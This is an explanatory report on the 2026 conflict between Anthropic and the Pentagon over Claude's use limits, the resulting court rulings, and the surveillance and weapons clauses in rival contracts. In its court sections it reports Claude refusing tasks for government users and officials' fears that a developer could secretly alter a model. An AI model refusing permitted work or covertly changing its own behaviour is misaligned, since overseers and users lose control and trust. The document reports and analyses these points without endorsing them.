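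That reversal is weak evidence of how much agencies wanted Claude, because GSA was complying with a court. The October 2026 agreement is better evidence, because GSA could have let the old deal run out at the end of the month but signed a new one while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. The Department of Health and Human Services had also given the company a contract without competition, and Wilkinson thought Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appeared "solid". But GSA may have acted partly out of legal caution, since dropping the company two months after the California court's ruling against the government could have led to another lawsuit.

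## What did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon, and what followed?

The dispute began in sales negotiations over adding Claude to GenAI.mil. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began its lawsuit in March 2026, the Pentagon first demanded during those negotiations that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Later in 2025, it extended the demand to every current and future deployment of Claude. Anthropic refused only two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

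### What the two limits covered

The Pentagon was already using Claude under terms that contained both limits. Anthropic says that no official had complained about those terms before.

Anthropic's weapons limit applied only to fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". He accepted that even fully autonomous ones might become necessary. Claude could therefore help the military find targets and plan strikes, as long as a person made the final decision. In describing the limit, Anthropic didn't specify how much thought that person had to give the decision, so an officer who approved a machine's list of targets after a quick glance would probably have satisfied it.

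The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and only from mass surveillance. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and Anthropic's government terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis. An agency could use Claude to sift the communications of people in other countries without breaching either limit. It could probably also use Claude to investigate an individual American, though Anthropic's public statements didn't define where "mass" surveillance starts.

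### The January instruction

The Pentagon's demand became general policy on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole department. In the memo (Department of War, 2026), he told officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

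Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard for military force in general, not a higher one written for AI. In the memo, Hegseth also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as people intend. Anthropic could hardly have agreed with that ranking, since it was arguing that current models were too unreliable for some weapons.

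Hegseth did not name any company in the memo. When he announced soon afterwards that the Pentagon was adding Grok to its suppliers, he attacked AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking, that he meant Anthropic. This was an unfair description of Claude, which, according to Amodei, the military was already using for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

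### From Venezuela to the ultimatum

In February Axios reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation in Venezuela in which US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role remains unclear. The report did not by itself suggest a breach of either of Anthropic's limits, since the operation was abroad and nobody had described a weapon that fired on its own.

Questions about the raid still made relations worse. Anthropic's complaint cites a Fox News report of 16 February that they had prompted the Pentagon to review the company as a possible supply chain risk. That day, a Pentagon source told Axios that removing Claude would be an "enormous pain" but that the department would punish Anthropic for "forcing our hand". Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

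Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the Pentagon would "love" to work with the company. He then demanded that it accept the Pentagon's terms by Friday. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* reported that he threatened to cancel the company's $200 million contract and either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Afterwards a senior official set the deadline at 5:01 p.m. Eastern time on 27 February and said the Pentagon would both apply the label and invoke the Act.

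Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. He acknowledged the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and he offered to help with the changeover and keep Claude available in the meantime. The Pentagon had alternatives by then. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI had just become the second developer, after Anthropic, to win approval for classified work.

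### The orders of 27 February

Trump posted his order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. Eastern time, before the deadline. Hegseth posted at 5:14 p.m., thirteen minutes after the deadline. *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Nguyen, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he insisted on "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk but required it to keep providing its services for up to six months.

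Hegseth went further and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting. Anthropic said he had no legal power to do this, and most legal experts agreed, according to Fortune (2026).

The talks may still have been under way when Hegseth posted. A source told Axios that Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at that moment (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans that the government had bought from data brokers, including location, web browsing and financial records.

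That offer matters a lot for judging the dispute, but the report of it comes from one anonymous source. It is also a little hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), released that evening, in which the company said it had heard nothing directly about the status of the negotiations. Anthropic might have meant only that nobody had formally told it the talks were over.

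That Friday, OpenAI's Sam Altman questioned the Pentagon's "threatening" approach and suggested that the company shared Anthropic's limits, according to PBS. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

### The March designation

Anthropic received the formal designation at 8:48 p.m. on 4 March, in two letters dated the day before. Each letter relied on a different law, so the company later had to challenge the designation in two courts. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had announced the designation was "effective immediately".

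According to Anthropic's complaint, one of the letters was two pages long and stated that using the company's products in certain Pentagon systems presented a supply chain risk, and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The letter did not explain what the risk was.

The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. On that reading, the boot supplier could keep its accounting software. Amodei also promised to supply the military at nominal cost during the changeover, and apologised for the tone of an internal post about the dispute that had leaked to the press.

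Trump was less conciliatory. "I fired Anthropic," he said the same day, adding that he had fired the company "like dogs" (The Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March. It later won in the California court but lost in the appeals court in Washington (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon said throughout that it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic refused. In its first court response, it said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*). Michael told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. He added that people have to "trust your military to do the right thing".

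The Pentagon objected mainly to letting a supplier set the limits. Otherwise, it could have accepted them and given up almost nothing. Michael wrote that the department would always follow the law but would not "bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company", and he had earlier called Anthropic's position "not democratic".

The worry behind this is reasonable, because contract terms need interpretation and a commander in the middle of a war doesn't want to consult a company's lawyers. Missile defence is a good example, since an interceptor may have to fire faster than a person can decide. Anthropic said in February that the military could use its models for missile defence, according to an NBC News report cited in Anthropic's complaint. That answer was accommodating, but the Pentagon could object that it shouldn't have needed an answer from Anthropic at all.

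Anthropic replied that it did not want to take part in operational decisions and that its limits covered broad areas of use and were set in advance. It also said the limits had not affected any government mission. Axios reported that Anthropic told the appeals court the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. These replies address fairly well the fear that Anthropic would interfere in the middle of an operation. They don't answer the objection that an elected government, not a company, should decide what the military may do.

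Michael's assurance about the law was also weaker than it sounded. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, including any policy against autonomous weapons. Whether the law bars mass surveillance of Americans depends on what counts as surveillance, the question at the centre of Anthropic's argument.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the law has not kept up with AI. Amodei's example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and combining them once took a great many analysts. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life "automatically and at massive scale". In an essay the month before, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he had described an AI that reads millions of people's conversations to "detect pockets of disloyalty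 forming".

This explains how both sides could say they opposed mass surveillance and still fail to agree. In Michael's view, the Pentagon would not break the law, and buying data is legal. In Amodei's view, an agency would be conducting mass surveillance if it fed the purchased records of millions of Americans into Claude, whether or not a law forbade it. If Axios's source was right about the offer on 27 February, the two sides disagreed about an actual practice, the analysis of purchased data, and the Pentagon's denials, though perhaps sincere, did not cover it.

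The argument about weapons rested instead on how well the technology works. Models sometimes invent facts and can give different answers to the same question. Anthropic said it had never trained or tested Claude to use lethal force without human oversight. It had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted.

The developer knows its model's failures better than any customer, and the January memo had made speed the priority. Both points weaken the reply I would expect from a weapons buyer, that it tests equipment itself and can decide when a product is good enough. If models become dependable enough and the military oversees them properly, Anthropic's reliability argument for this limit largely disappears, while its objection to surveillance gets stronger as models improve.

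### Was it contradictory to threaten both?

Amodei made the same objection as Duffy, calling the Pentagon's two main threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

The Pentagon could partly answer this by saying that Claude was valuable but that depending on a supplier with a veto was dangerous. It could then either use the Act to remove the veto or remove the supplier. The threats are consistent as alternatives, but they are much harder to reconcile in the version the senior official gave after the meeting, in which the Pentagon would both compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon's systems and label the company a risk to them.

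The answer also holds only if the danger came from the contract. If officials feared that Anthropic might tamper with Claude or train it to refuse orders, forcing an angry company to keep building the military's models would have increased that risk. Hegseth's memo called for giving soldiers new models within 30 days of public release, so the Pentagon would have needed the company's cooperation repeatedly.

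Officials' actions suggest they weren't very afraid of the software. They required six more months of service, and Michael was reportedly still offering a deal as the designation went out. An official whose job includes evaluating supply chain risks told Defense One that there was "no evidence of supply-chain risk" from Claude, according to Anthropic's complaint. The offer is stronger evidence than the six months, because signing a contract would not have made an unsafe model safe. The six months alone prove little, since a customer may sensibly keep a product it distrusts while it finds a replacement.

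### Claude in the Iran war

Within hours of Trump's order, the United States began a major air attack on Iran with the help of Claude, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the complaint. Fortune reported that the military was using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data.

Anthropic's limits allowed this as long as people made the decisions. The company was therefore supporting the use of its model in a war while suing the government over hypothetical uses. These positions were consistent, since Anthropic had always said it supported military work, and people who took its refusal as a stand against AI in warfare had misread it.

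In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International had described it as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch had called for a war crimes investigation. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, but that if it had, that use would not have violated the company's limits.

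No public evidence establishes that Claude was involved. Amodei plausibly doesn't know whether it was, because Anthropic cannot see what users ask Claude on classified networks. His second point is also correct under the terms as he had described them, which covered who makes the decision, not whether it is lawful or right. But that point is hard to reconcile with his argument about reliability. If a model makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, its advice to people who choose targets will contain mistakes too. A person is supposed to catch them, but the limit did not guarantee that the person would have the time or information to do so.

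### The removal

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. The work was difficult because Claude was deeply embedded in both the military's systems and its contractors' systems.

In June, Hegseth wrote on X that the department had kicked Anthropic "out of our building: forever" and that every day confirmed "it was the right move" (LaPresse, 2026). The department was still moving classified work to other models three months later. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters about 90% of it had moved. The work on Maven had moved "months ago", and Michael expected to finish the rest by the end of September.

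Michael said the change had "been great" and claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so and gave no figures. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is little evidence about the models themselves.

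Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic. He was probably right, because if the Pentagon had already been running a second model on its classified networks, it could have let Anthropic's contract end and switched, and would have had less reason to threaten compulsion.

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but the work overran because Claude was in so many systems.

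## What have the courts decided about the Pentagon's action against Anthropic?

Two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps Claude out of other contractors' military work. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a district judge in California, ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had stayed within its powers. Under both rulings, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude itself.

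### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws that a supplier has to challenge in different courts. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Anthropic could contest a designation under that law in an ordinary trial court, so it sued in California and challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's post in the same case. Under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions, so Anthropic filed a separate case there. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

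| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| The effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or the information on it |
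| Who may exclude a supplier | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required | Required, with a chance to respond, but an agency may delay it for an urgent national security interest |

The definitions are similar, but "adversary" normally means an enemy, while "any person" includes an American company with a valid contract. "Subvert" also implies bad intent more strongly than "manipulate" does.

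Section 3252 relies on checks inside the government instead of a warning to the supplier. The defence secretary must consult procurement officials, then tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California inferred that Congress had left out the usual hearing because most hostile suppliers would be foreigners with no right to due process.

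### The March injunction

Lin first blocked the government's actions temporarily. The Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued on 26 March, stopped federal agencies from carrying out Trump's order. It also stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before Trump and Hegseth posted. It didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it let the Pentagon move to other suppliers by any lawful means. Lin delayed the order's effect for seven days. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

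The injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation, which Lin had no power to review. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude under FASCSA, even though the injunction stopped it from using the other law.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses a suspension

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on. The court refused on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly. The three judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they had found almost no relevant precedent.

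The judges decided the request to suspend the designation by comparing the harm to each side. Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But Amodei had said that the designation wouldn't affect the vast majority of customers, and there was some evidence that the dispute had helped the company's sales, including his statement to staff that Claude was second in the app store. A suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war.

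The judges also treated the constitutional claims as mostly about money. They reasoned that Anthropic hadn't shown that the designation was stopping it from speaking, and that a hearing would mainly help it save contracts. Lin later took a different view, that losing constitutional rights is itself a harm that money can't repair.

The court told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. At the hearing in May, the judges disagreed about how much this mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Henderson said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

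Rao's point is true of every large AI model, so it can't by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic but kept its competitors. Katsas's concern applies better to Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon there were lawful tasks it did not want Claude to do.

### Lin's final ruling

Both sides in the California case agreed that Lin could decide it from the written record, according to Roger Parloff of the legal publication Lawfare. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on every claim but one, although it excused some of the agencies Anthropic had sued. The exception was the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, for which Lin found Anthropic's arguments too thin.

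To support its claim that the government retaliated against it for its speech, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected the speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government answered that this was a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin rejected that argument because Amodei had been publicly debating how the government should use AI, and because the Supreme Court has held that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern.

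The judge relied mainly on what officials had written to determine motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The Pentagon justified the Section 3252 designation with a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating with the company. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it had failed to do so. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. Courts apply a test more favorable to the government when it manages its own contractors, but Lin held that this test didn't apply to a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies. She added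 that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

**Due process.** Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. She thought a warning could have changed the outcome, because Michael's memo rested on a mistaken fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had no technical means of doing either on the Pentagon's systems. By the time of the final ruling, the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of Claude.

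Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at hacking and other covert sabotage, so it applied poorly to an openly stated contract term. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking hard questions or bargaining stubbornly. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It did not discuss any milder measures in its six identical letters to congressional committees, and it got the risk assessment from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

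These procedural findings are the hardest part of the ruling to dispute because they don't depend on anyone's motives. The Pentagon said a reorganisation had moved AI risk assessments to Michael's office, but it hadn't changed the regulation. It also called the errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because nobody could be sure that Hegseth would have made the same decision with better information.

The contractor ban was the easiest question because the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for it, though its lawyers had earlier refused to accept an injunction against enforcing it. Lin also ruled that the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they ordered staff to stop using Claude. She rejected that claim against NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and three other agencies because there wasn't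 enough evidence that their decisions were final.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They agreed with the Pentagon that continuing to use Claude created the kind of risk the law covers.

The D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the statute depended on two verbs, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, neither verb requires bad intent, so a company that trains its model to refuse a task manipulates how the product works and denies its use to the customer. CCIA quotes the majority as saying that what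 mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

The majority concluded that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would do what it needed, mainly because Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and because Anthropic and the Pentagon had recently disagreed over whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

The judges rejected the speech claim because they thought the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. They rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to object.

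The majority also deferred heavily to the executive. In its view, "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read its text and history as covering "nefarious actors" who subvert products by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

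The text gives each side some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, so the majority can argue that it chose not to require malice for the others. But "otherwise manipulate" follows a list that includes sabotage, and a general phrase at the end of a list usually refers to similar things. Henderson's reading also fits the name of the law better, since few people would describe a disagreement about licence terms as a threat to supply chain security. Against her reading, a product's refusal can harm an operation whether or not anyone meant harm.

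### Where the two courts disagree

The statutory rulings can both be correct, because Lin interpreted "adversary" and the D.C. Circuit interpreted "any person". The courts' constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, and Michael's memo came up in both courts.

Some of the evidence about motive supports the D.C. Circuit's view. On 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused the contract term, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted it. Michael also told Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal, which suggests that signing would have solved most of the problem. Lin answered that the government was negotiating privately and, separately, punishing Anthropic publicly. She noted that the press had reported the dispute before Hegseth made his threat.

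Michael's memo supports both explanations. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when it went to the press. The government may have had both motives, in which case the result depends on whether it would have acted over the contract dispute alone. That dispute would plausibly have led it to act on the Pentagon's own systems, but it's much less plausible that it would have led Trump to ban Claude from the civilian agencies or Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Lin was judging all of these actions together, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA exclusion.

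Lin thought the "very close" email also showed that the security explanation was a pretext. The Pentagon's lawyers made that conclusion harder to rebut when they told her they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract.

The courts also described the military operation differently. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute that left the Pentagon uncertain about Claude. Lin found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier, that the company had done nothing to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. Her more detailed account makes the incident look like weak evidence that Claude would fail in a later operation, though an official who depended on the software might still have found the executive's question worrying.

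The disagreement over notice comes partly from the laws themselves. FASCSA allows an agency to exclude a supplier first and hear from it later if the need is urgent. Lin found no urgency that could justify the Section 3252 designation. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which said the government should normally have warned Hesai, which it had labelled a Chinese military company. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months makes an emergency harder to believe, although the Pentagon could have had an urgent reason to stop adding Claude to new systems while removing it from existing ones.

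### What each ruling leaves in force

The FASCSA exclusion stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The exclusion doesn't apply to contractors' other business.

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon. She found that Anthropic was entitled to have the Section 3252 designation set aside and to a permanent injunction, with the details to follow in a separate order. She refused to delay the injunction by seven days. Civilian agencies therefore don't have to obey Trump's order, and contractors can ignore Hegseth's wider ban. But her decision on Section 3252 does little for Anthropic at the Pentagon, which also excluded the company under FASCSA. That exclusion remains in force and has much the same effect there.

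The Pentagon could have ended its own contracts without either designation, so the remaining dispute is largely about subcontractors. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't address the risk of Anthropic working as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael hadn't raised this problem in his memo and that the normal rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Those rules generally give a company more chance to defend itself, which is a good reason to use them against an American supplier.

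Agencies other than the Pentagon could also use FASCSA. Lin barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but an agency head could still make a separate finding about Claude and try to exclude it under the D.C. Circuit's broad definition. Anthropic would then have to challenge the exclusion in that court.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or through the full court (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Anthropic argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also said that Hegseth had skipped the warning Congress required and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's and with earlier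 cases. Its main concern, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, was the risk that the government would punish US companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

"Virtually unchecked" slightly exaggerates, because the Pentagon still has to make written findings and defend them in court. But the findings are easy to make if any restriction built into a product can count as manipulation, and judges who defer heavily on national security won't often reject them. A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop.

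The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts turn down most requests for rehearing, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's ruling make this case a stronger candidate than most.

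If the full court adopted Henderson's reading of FASCSA, it could strike down the exclusion without deciding whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. That would help Anthropic and other contractors, but Congress could undo it by rewriting the definition. A First Amendment ruling would be harder to undo, and it would require the judges to say when a company's refusal of a contract term is part of a public argument and when it is only a business decision.

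## Do the limits in the OpenAI, Google and xAI military contracts bind?

OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed agreements for classified military work on terms close to those Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon may use their models for anything lawful, though OpenAI's and Google's agreements state some limits. Such a limit constrains the Pentagon only if it forbids something the law allows, and most of the known limits are very weak by that test. The main exception is a passage on surveillance that OpenAI added three days after signing.

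None of the three companies has published its full contract. OpenAI released several paragraphs, the press has quoted one sentence of Google's terms, and almost nothing is public about xAI's.

### OpenAI's original text

OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday, 27 February, according to the commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, who relied partly on private sources. Most of the text that OpenAI published repeats existing rules:

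| Subject | What the Pentagon agreed to | Does it forbid anything the law allows? |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols | Hardly, since the Pentagon sets its own requirements and the text names no protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | The model won't independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No |
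| Other high-stakes decisions | The model won't take decisions for which the same rules require a person's approval | No |
| Weapons testing | Rigorous testing before use, under a Pentagon directive of January 2023 | No, though it may hold the Pentagon to the 2023 version |
| Private information | Compliance with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance laws and Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose | No |
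| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Probably not |
| Domestic policing | Only what the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's part in law enforcement, and other laws permit | No |
| Surveillance of Americans (added 2 March) | No deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with purchased data | Yes, on an ordinary reading |

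A clause that repeats the law still has some value, because OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the clause. But the Pentagon's lawyers will usually decide what the law allows, and OpenAI may never hear of their decision.

In public, OpenAI described its weapons limit much more broadly than the contract does. It announced a "red line" against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exception for uses the rules allow. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) told Hegseth in a July letter that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on them, Directive 3000.09, calls for designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. If the Pentagon approved a fully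 autonomous weapon under its own directive, OpenAI would have no ground to object under its published clause. Anthropic's limit would have applied whatever the directive allowed.

The original wording on surveillance has a similar weakness. Almost any official monitoring programme has some internal rules, so a Pentagon lawyer could easily argue that it was not "unconstrained".

### The addition of 2 March

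Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had moved too fast, and on 2 March the company published two new sentences. One bars intentional use of the system "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this ban rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

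The new restriction goes beyond the law. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, noted that intelligence agencies can currently use commercial databases to analyse Americans "without recourse". He said the restriction was needed, provided the Pentagon carries it out in good faith.

The addition also makes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic harder to explain. If Axios's anonymous source was right, the Pentagon was still asking Anthropic on 27 February to permit analysis of purchased data on Americans. Three days later it accepted wording from OpenAI that appears to forbid such analysis. Officials may have read the new wording narrowly, or objected less to the limit than to how Anthropic insisted on it.

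OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, won't use the service without a new agreement. That would exclude the offices most likely to do this kind of work. But the two sentences OpenAI published don't include this restriction, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a contract term or only an assurance.

### Does the contract freeze today's law?

OpenAI says that because its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", the Pentagon must follow those rules even if Congress or the Pentagon later loosens them. According to thezvi, almost every legal opinion on the published text contradicted this.

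The contract's text supports the sceptics. It gives an issue date only for Directive 3000.09, in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", with no date. The contract also cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs wiretapping for intelligence, but 1978 is part of the law's name, and people who cite the Act normally mean the version in force. Another citation is to Executive Order 12333, which sets rules for intelligence agencies, and a president can rewrite that order without Congress.

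OpenAI may have an unpublished clause that holds the government to today's law even if the law changes, although it introduced the paragraphs it released as "the relevant language". Such a clause would protect Americans only from a worse law, since today's law already lets agencies buy their location records. The language added on 2 March protects better against a change in the law because it contains its own prohibition. But a government lawyer could still use its opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", to dispute how far that prohibition reaches.

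### What OpenAI's other protections could catch

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It says its cloud-only deployment, filters and security-cleared staff will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

The cloud-only condition keeps the model off drones and other equipment in the field, which would rule it out for a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its connection. A model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a connected weapon. Thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the condition made no difference because models that choose targets would run in the cloud anyway, while OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Each company had a reason to favour its own answer, and either could be right depending on the weapon.

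OpenAI's filters could probably catch a blunt request to list everyone who attended a protest. They would be less likely to catch it if an analyst split the job into small steps or replaced names with numbers. The text alone also doesn't show whether a judge issued a warrant or where the data came from. OpenAI would therefore have to choose between blocking some lawful work and letting some disguised surveillance through.

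It is unclear whether OpenAI may block lawful work at all. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed that a developer who accepts "all lawful use" can't then build filters to refuse lawful requests. On that view, filters can enforce only the limits in the contract, which makes the 2 March addition more important. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, but it hasn't published a clause that grants this. Refusals also became riskier after the D.C. Circuit's ruling in September, because the Pentagon can now cite them as a reason to exclude a supplier.

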